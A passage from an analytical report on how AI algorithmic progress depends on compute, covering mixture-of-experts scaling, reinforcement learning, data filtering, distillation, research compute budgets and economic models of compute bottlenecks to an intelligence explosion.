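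| Tian and colleagues | About 4.6× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 7.2× at 10²² | 1.26× | Runs up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and one larger pair |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, over 40× beyond 10²⁵ | About 1.15× | Runs of roughly 10²⁰ FLOP or less |

The two scaling studies' estimates differ by a factor of more than four at 10²⁰ FLOP. Krajewski's models were sparser, with 64 times as many parameters in each expert layer as a token uses, but this explains little of the difference, because Tian's formula gives only about 5.5× for a model that uses one expert in 64. Training length may matter more. Tian and colleagues trained each model on more than three times the most efficient number of tokens, as developers often do, while Krajewski's 20× compares models trained on the most efficient number.

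In 2022 Clark and colleagues concluded that dense models would overtake sparse ones as models grew. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this conclusion to training every model on 130 billion tokens, which left the larger ones undertrained. When they increased the amount of data along with model size, the sparse models stayed ahead.

Their fitted curves also suggest why the gain grows slowly. When expert size is fixed, loss falls with compute at almost the same rate for both designs, with exponents of 0.0645 for sparse models and 0.0632 for dense ones. This difference alone would increase the gain by only about 5% per tenfold increase in compute. Much of the remaining growth comes from a design change, dividing the experts more finely as budgets rise. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), also identifies conditions under which extra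 experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged.

The gain from mixture-of-experts over dense Transformers probably depends on scale, but much less than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM did. A tenfold increase in compute raises the mixture-of-experts gain by about 15% to 26%, but more than doubles the Transformer's. If compute grows 4.1× a year, the mixture-of-experts gain rises by 9% to 15% a year instead of staying at a constant 2×.

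The size of the gain matters more for the historical total. Replacing the flat 2× with Tian's estimate would raise the 3,360× total for 2023 to about 12,000×, if the gains did not overlap. That would be much closer to the 22,000× trend, but it would include gains from finely divided experts, which developers adopted only after 2023.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a language model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. According to Forethought, it has probably produced the largest leap in AI performance of the past few years.

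The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 64 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is about 6% if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries and 99.9% if it succeeds once in ten. A modest improvement in the starting model can therefore make a useless set of problems useful for training. Because more pretraining compute usually raises the success rate, the same reinforcement learning method may fail on a small model and work well on a large one.

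Developers can also get past this threshold without scaling up, by starting with easier problems, giving credit for partial solutions, or first training the model on worked answers from a stronger one. Reinforcement learning needs a capable starting model, and compute is one way to get it.

Forethought also cites work in which small models stopped improving at much lower scores than larger ones. Such a result is hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain. If reinforcement learning takes a small model to 40% on a test and no further, but takes a large model to 70%, then no amount of it will get the small model to 60%. The compute the two models need to reach 60% therefore cannot be compared as a ratio. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists reinforcement learning among the advances that cannot really be expressed as efficiency.

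To measure properly how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on scale, researchers would apply the same method to models that differ only in pretraining compute, using several amounts of reinforcement learning compute for each. They would then compare the results with those from using the extra compute for more pretraining. This would separate two easily confused effects on the benefit, that of the starting model's scale and that of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

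No such comparison has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished and that outsiders lack data on how much compute AI developers use after pretraining. Forethought adds that the method probably matters most for tasks unlike those in training, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure that kind of generalisation.

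Forethought nevertheless considers strong scale dependence likely. Reinforcement learning's need for some early successes is a good reason to expect a threshold, but not evidence of how fast the gain grows above it. A threshold could still make compute and measured efficiency jump together, because a larger training run might raise a model's success rate just enough for reinforcement learning to start working on many tasks at once. The faster rise in Epoch AI's capability index after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024 is consistent with this account, but equally consistent with researchers having simply worked out how to use the method.

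### How much comes from data

Better data may account for more of recent progress than better model design. People often argue this by comparing Qwen3, a 2025 model, with Llama 2, from two years earlier. Their designs are very similar, but Qwen3 performs far better, and its training data contain much more material close to the tasks used to judge models. The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3's data set was also larger, so some of the improvement came from extra training compute.

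The small open project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better data (8×), better learning algorithms (5×) and tuning the software to the hardware (2.5×), though these numbers are guesses chosen to fit the total.

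An experiment from September 2026 directly measured the contributions of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and was filtered by a trained classifier.

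The researchers trained models on different combinations of recipes and data, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and adjusting the size of each model to suit its compute budget. They could not fairly compare pretraining loss across datasets, so they used the average score on ten relatively easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7×.

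They also concluded that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. In a grid of all 49 combinations, a fixed effect for the recipe plus one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% included random noise as well as any interaction.

That result is about test scores, and the gains overlap much more when measured in compute. Changing both recipe and data gave a 1.57× improvement a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give about 44×, which overstates the combined gain about threefold, much as in the comparison with LSTMs. The benchmarks may explain part of the shortfall, because scores close to random guessing change little as compute increases.

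The 12.0× figure is also specific to small models and to these tests. Modern filters often select the kind of educational text that helps with multiple-choice questions. The Pile, a varied collection including code and legal opinions, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, although its variety might have helped on other tasks. The experiment does not show whether the advantage of newer data would grow or shrink in a leading model, because it covered a narrow range of compute.

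### Filtering helps less as compute grows

The gain from filtering training data appears to shrink with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They used small random samples to represent the whole archive and trained models on each version for as long as loss kept improving, often repeating the text many times.

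The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. In the smallest sample, of 670 million tokens, it overtook all five filtered versions once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough. The researchers measured loss on three collections of cleaner text, so its advantage did not come from testing the models on junk.

A small model has limited capacity, so what it learns from poor text displaces something more useful. A large model can learn to treat poor text separately and still extract information from it. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped the larger models, perhaps because related words still appeared together. Filtering also reduces the amount of text, which forces a developer with plenty of compute to train on the remaining text repeatedly.

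A data filter's compute-equivalent gain falls from above 1 to below 1 as training compute grows, whereas the Transformer's gain rises. A surge in compute would therefore reduce the measured benefit of filtering.

The crossover is still far away for the full archive. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would beat training on the tokens kept by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grows 5× a year, closing that gap would take nearly five years. The direction of the effect is better supported than the date, because the projection extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times larger and covers only dense models without synthetic data.

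Part of the 12.0× gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP probably came from filtering, and that part may be smaller in leading models. The result does not apply to new material, such as solutions written by experts or new environments for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish filtering, which looks like a one-time boost, from the supply of data for later training, which developers may be able to keep expanding.

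### Compute hidden in synthetic data

Some of the best new training data come from other AI models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". More generally, developers use strong models to write synthetic data, such as exercises, solutions and explanations. The usual measure of training compute counts only the operations used to train the student, not those used to train or run the teacher.

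Suppose a student model with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 100 billion. Training the student takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. If an older method needed 6 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same performance, the apparent efficiency gain is 10×. But generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so generating the data took another 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Including that compute reduces the gain to 2.3×.

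Training the teacher model might have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, and it is not obvious how much of that to count toward one student model. Counting all of it would be unreasonable if the teacher also serves customers and trains many other models, but counting none of it makes the student look independent of large-scale compute.

Small models can improve because large ones do, which matters for forecasts. When a developer spends more on its leading model, that model becomes a better teacher, and the next generation of small models needs less compute of its own to reach a given standard. In a study of the small models, this gain will appear as algorithmic progress even if the distillation method has not changed. Byrnes proposes that this is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen about 3× a year. It could also raise estimates of catch-up progress, such as Scher's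 16× to 60× a year.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of these gains comes from teacher models. The student benefits from the teacher's compute, but the accounting makes this benefit look like an improvement in algorithms. Because the teacher has to exist before it can produce data, a jump in the compute of leading models might show up in the efficiency of small models some months later, in the same year or the next.

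### Whether labs would find other methods with fixed compute

All this evidence comes from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and that growth may have shaped which methods researchers found. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this possibility in terms of directed technical change, the economic idea that innovators concentrate on methods that make good use of whatever is becoming abundant.

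They contrast the usual assumption that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency times training compute, C = A × T, with an extreme version of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this second model, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 would increase capability tenfold in the first model but leave it unchanged in the second until compute also grew. If the world resembles the second model, automating AI research could produce excellent algorithms that nobody has enough compute to use.

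However, the second model treats the kind of algorithm as fixed. A lab that expects its next training run to be five times larger has good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs, and little reason to perfect those that help only in small ones. Many of the methods discovered so far would then depend on scale, even if methods that don't were just as easy to find. If compute stopped growing, labs would redirect their research, and progress might slow much less than the historical record suggests.

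This is a sound objection to treating the past mix of methods as fixed. It matters for estimates such as Forethought's that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months in practice. Forethought warns that such a figure is a poor guide to the future, because each new level of compute may make possible methods unlike earlier ones.

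The history of the Transformer only partly fits the objection. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the original models used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and matched older translation systems that used 20 to 50 times more compute, so the inventors did not need the prospect of far larger runs to find the design worthwhile. Growing compute may have affected which methods lasted more than which ones researchers discovered, because developers kept the designs that still worked as models grew.

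The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence of how fast algorithmic progress is when people work with limited compute. Its rate of about 1.6× a year is roughly half the standard 3× estimate for the field. But the competitors are a small group, and a leading lab might do better if it put its whole research staff on the same problem.

Some cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with restricted access to advanced chips, as a second example. Josephson notes that it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and that the company's most important methods work best at scale. The limited access to chips seems to have led DeepSeek to use large models efficiently rather than develop algorithms for small ones.

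Directed technical change therefore matters most if compute stops growing for a long time, because labs would have years to redirect their research. It has much less bearing on whether compute and efficiency jump in the same year, because a larger training run benefits immediately from existing methods, while a new research programme takes time to produce better ones.

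## Compute as an input to algorithm research

Researchers need compute to find a better training method and to check that it works, even when the method helps small and large models equally. More compute can therefore speed up algorithmic progress as well as allow larger training runs. The size of the speedup depends on whether careful thought, by people or AI systems, can replace some of the experiments.

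### Where research compute goes

Most of the compute that developers use for research and development does not go into training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about 10% of that on the final training runs that directly produced released models.

The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a spread of two years, which puts the research cost incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of each released model. Training GPT-4.5 probably took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million, so this model may account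 for most of the roughly $500 million spent on final runs.

The remaining 90% is an upper limit on experiment compute, because it includes generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released, as well as trial runs and basic research.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar split at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. Epoch AI cites both companies as evidence that learning from rivals does not remove the cost of experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the frontier can skip most experiments by copying what works elsewhere, but the share falls to 12.2% without the company's Hailuo models, whose training cost is very uncertain.

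These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug. If a dollar spent on the other work bought half as many operations as a dollar on final runs, final runs would make up about 18% of OpenAI's research FLOP.

Coding agents now compete for the same chips. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference, which means running trained models to help write and test code, grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share, but it must have started at 1% or less, since a 100-fold increase cannot take it past 100%. The company cautions that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

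A coding agent does work that would otherwise need a person, so developers are starting to buy research labour in the form of compute. They can then use a surge in compute both to run more experiments and to add labour for planning and analysing them.

### How much compute past innovations used

Published research gives a rough idea of how much compute it takes to develop a new method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in today's largest training runs. Those for FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

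Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. These methods perform a mathematically equivalent calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But they may still need a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took hardware capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, nearly 600 times the capacity used to develop the Transformer.

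Among the other innovations, the FLOP used grew about 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more on compute.

Training compute for leading models grew faster still, at 4× to 5× a year. If both trends held for five years, the typical published experiment would shrink by a factor of 10 to 30 relative to the largest training runs. This suggests that researchers can learn a good deal from experiments that use far less compute than frontier training runs. But the evidence is incomplete, because Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at scale. Developers may have done much of that work privately.

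Barnett also calculated that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and adds that researchers facing a limit would probably use their compute more carefully. The same limits would rule out more innovations in future, because on the current trend the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

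However, the count gives every innovation the same weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the progress up to 2023 to just two changes: the Transformer, which took little compute to test, and the Chinchilla rule, which took a lot. Losing half of the innovations could therefore eliminate much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for the output that a set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

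dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(E, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. E is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into research effort. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. θ is a constant.

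The shape of F depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research effort however much labour a lab adds.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weight:

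F = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L. The table gives research effort relative to its starting level when a lab adds labour but no compute.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
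| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No ceiling |

The highest result is less than two and a half times the lowest with 10 times the labour, and about 15 times the lowest with 100 times the labour. Data from periods of modest change therefore cannot easily show what would happen if AI systems multiplied research labour a thousandfold.

For small changes, the effect of extra compute on research effort can be estimated from a lab's budget without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that, when a lab minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending. If experiment compute takes 60% of the research budget, 1% more of it raises research effort by about 0.6%. This is because a lab getting more from its last dollar of compute than from its last dollar of salaries would move money into compute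 until the two were equal. Labs do not publish these shares, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what labs spend on inference for research.

### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper relative to labour. A lab that minimises its costs will choose its inputs so that

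log(E/L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is above 1 if compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the wage relative to the price of compute. The estimate of σ from 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with experiment compute divided by training compute, which is proportional to the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest training runs. This number may be what matters, because results from a small experiment may not carry over to a leading model. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour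 achieves nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

The two results differ because the price of compute fell by one measure and rose by the other. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute rather than wages. The price of an operation was falling, so this looks like a switch to the cheaper input, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of an operation fell, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs that spend a growing share of their budgets on an input that is getting more expensive probably cannot do without it, as one would expect with complements.

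The data are too limited to show which definition is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute. They took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending was 1:3 in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that much of the spending labelled as training did not go to final runs, and that the true ratio for OpenAI was closer to 9:1. Any constant ratio would give the same two estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. This is especially true of the −0.10 estimate, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

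The assumption also explains why the near-frontier version fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. Experiment compute is a third of training compute in these data, and the regression controls for training compute, so the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation. Once training compute is fixed, prices can explain only the number of employees, so the close fit is not evidence that near-frontier experiments are the right input.

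The standard error also understates the uncertainty in the estimate for raw compute. The estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), just inside the range for complements, when compute prices are calculated another way. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

How easily research labor can substitute for compute matters most for a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms let more AI systems do research on the same chips, and progress speeds up without new hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, this is possible as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly (φ + λ > 1). If σ is below 1, it requires φ above 1, which would also allow a fixed number of human researchers to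 produce explosive progress on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate if labour is the only input that matters. In that case returns need to be above 1, and the central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the limited data suggest that a software-only acceleration is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to leading training runs, and it is unclear whether they must.

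### The case for a weaker bottleneck

Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and a well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed it up only about sixfold with the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this comparison makes compute look more limiting than it is.

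Part of the argument is about the quality of the evidence. Estimates from industry often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best rather than its median researcher. The median answer was six times.

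Forethought's most important point is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a lab can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to the production function F then double. Because F has constant returns to scale, research effort also doubles, whatever the value of σ.

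This would remove the bottleneck unless experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not help in that case, because they raise the effective compute of the largest run and the experiments in the same proportion. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

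The reply is weaker for a single company, because a lab that increases its experiment budget as fast as its training budget can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, even if the world runs fewer. Barnett's data give Forethought's view some support, since published experiments grew more slowly than leading training runs. A yearly record of experiment sizes inside one large lab would be much better evidence.

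AI researchers could also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully and stopping bad ones early. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, provides some direct evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 used compute more efficiently when it thought more. A version set up to think at great length often wrote numerical predictions before an experiment and listed conditions for stopping it. This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the model's usual maximum setting, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this comparison is compatible with no gain.

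Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In this range, the bottleneck would have little effect until AI had increased research labour by several orders of magnitude, and the ceiling on the speed of research would be at least about 30 times today's speed. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The case against a low ceiling is reasonable, but Forethought bases its range for σ largely on judgement and conversations with researchers rather than on measurements of AI research.

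### Time horizons in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. They wanted to forecast how METR's time horizon would change if compute growth slowed. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate.

They first apply the usual A × T assumption to the time horizon, Y:

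Y = f(A × T)

Better algorithms come from experiments, and they may become harder to find as efficiency rises:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this growth rate, and past progress lowers it. For the rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. Writing g for growth rates measured in logarithms, this means that λ × g_E = β × g_A, or

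g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

The growth of the time horizon is the combined growth of training compute and efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute, γ:

g_Y = γ × (g_T + g_A)

Finally, they assume that labs divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting gives

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

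Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, time horizons will keep growing at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute would then eventually lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to fourteen.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their training methods but differ in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in log time horizon within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how compute was split between parameters and data. The fit spans about four orders of magnitude of training compute, although the line flattens somewhat at the highest compute levels. Most of the time horizons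 were inferred from other benchmarks, so this is a consistency check rather than strong evidence. The comparison also cannot show that experiments cause algorithmic progress, since methods do not change within a family.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and on the assumptions that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that FLOP per dollar improves at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays near its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows.

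On this path, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because systems reach a given task length later than at 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth.

Delays would be longer still if compute brings diminishing returns. If γ falls as compute grows, the projected delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. Continued growth in the number of human researchers would make much less difference. If it kept its previous pace, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

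Leaving out AI systems that do research would be a larger omission. Labour does not appear in the model's main equation for algorithmic progress, so even a million AI researchers could not speed up that progress. The model therefore rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues state. Their forecast holds only if compute is the bottleneck, and it would stop applying once such an acceleration began.

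A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026. In their model, such an acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity while the company's models improved by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point seems to be increasing.

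The equation for algorithmic progress also shows how quickly a jump in compute would raise algorithmic efficiency. Suppose experiment compute has been tripling every year and suddenly doubles relative to that trend. With λ = 1 and the ratio λ/β = 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, algorithmic efficiency would be about 1.4 times its own trend after six months, 1.6 times after a year, and eventually 1.9 times. A scale-dependent algorithm gives its extra gain as soon as the larger training run takes place, but gains from extra experiments build up over months and may fall partly in the next calendar year.

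### If compute stops growing or falls

A slowdown is plausible because AI investment is already very large. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and that building out compute faster would require dramatic economic changes.

The AI Futures Model, a simulation by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes human and AI labour as well as experiment compute. With one set of parameters, it projects that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, so the remaining progress takes about four times as long. Progress from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, also slows, taking more than five years instead of 1.3.

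The fourfold slowdown has two causes. Training compute stops growing, which removes roughly half of overall progress in this calculation. Algorithmic progress continues, but averages about half its normal speed over the twelve years because experiment compute also stops growing.

A pause in compute growth delays a milestone much less if it starts shortly beforehand than if it starts earlier. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, automated coding arrives in March 2031, after 2.2 years rather than 1.2. A lab whose compute stops growing still has all its chips, so algorithmic progress hardly changes at first. The shortfall builds up over the years as the lab misses experiments it would otherwise have run.

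These results depend on how much compute adds to research effort, which the modellers took from interviews and surveys. In the AI Futures Model, ten times more experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. A hundred times more coding labour only doubles it, and coding labour alone can never raise it more than 15-fold. Compute is thus a strong bottleneck in this model too, but labour can still improve algorithms when compute is flat. In Whitfill and colleagues' main equation, by contrast, flat compute would make the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency fall steadily towards zero.

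Cutting compute has a more immediate effect than stopping its growth. A modified version of the AI Futures Model implies that a tenfold cut in all of a company's research compute, including compute for training runs and AI researchers, would make progress about six times slower than holding compute constant, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before AI automates coding, progress would be about five times slower.

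After a tenfold cut in compute, the company's progress at first slows tenfold, because it can do only a tenth as much training each day. Progress then partly recovers as the company finds better algorithms and trains with them. It does not recover fully because the company can run fewer experiments to find those algorithms, and it needs better ones to reach any given capability with less training compute. In the simplified formula behind this estimate, the slowdown is a power of the size of the cut, so if a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, a fivefold cut slows it about 3.5-fold.

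## How investment moves compute, staff and data together

The supply of chips depends largely on how much money AI developers can earn and raise, though forecasts of a compute slowdown take it as given. The same money pays for researchers and training data, so a change in funding can affect several inputs at once. Better models can in turn bring in more funding.

### What one budget buys

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. The estimates cover experiments as well as the final training run, and charge each project for the value its chips lost while in use. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, research staff 29% to 49% (including pay in company shares), and energy 2% to 6%.

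Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost from $4 million to $90 million, but the staff share of the total cost hardly changed. OpenAI seems to have spent many times more while dividing the money in much the same way. These shares are rough because the researchers left out payments for data and assumed, for most of the models, that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the project.

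Newer figures cover whole companies instead of single models. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

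All three spent more than half of the money on compute. The Anthropic figures are the least certain because they rest on press reports of the company's projections.

Anthropic has since applied to list its shares, which made its quarterly results public. The table below combines revenue and operating results from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) with compute costs from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's nine-month total and its second-quarter ratio of revenue to compute.

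| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Compute and infrastructure | Compute share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | $3.4bn | 53% |
| April–June | $11.6bn | $10.6bn | $5.6bn | 53% |
| July–September | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | $9.9bn | 56% |

Anthropic's expenses grew 2.7-fold in two quarters, and compute's share of them rose only slightly. Third-quarter expenses included $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, and without those charges compute's share would be 64%. Even so, spending on compute and spending on everything else clearly rose together. The figures include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how the company divides its research budget.

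Spending on compute, staff and data can rise together over several years as a lab's budget grows, but within a single year's fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the others. For example, if a lab with $10 billion to spend in a year allocates 30% to staff and then has to raise pay by 20% to keep its researchers, it will have $0.6 billion less for chips and data.

### How fast the inputs grow

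Most of the available growth rates are for staff, chips and revenue:

| Series | Growth a year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading labs | 2× to 3× | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI data in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2× to 3× | 2022–2024 | Whitfill and Wu's data in Cunningham and colleagues |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing capacity | About 3.3× | 2026 estimate | Epoch AI data in Cunningham and colleagues |
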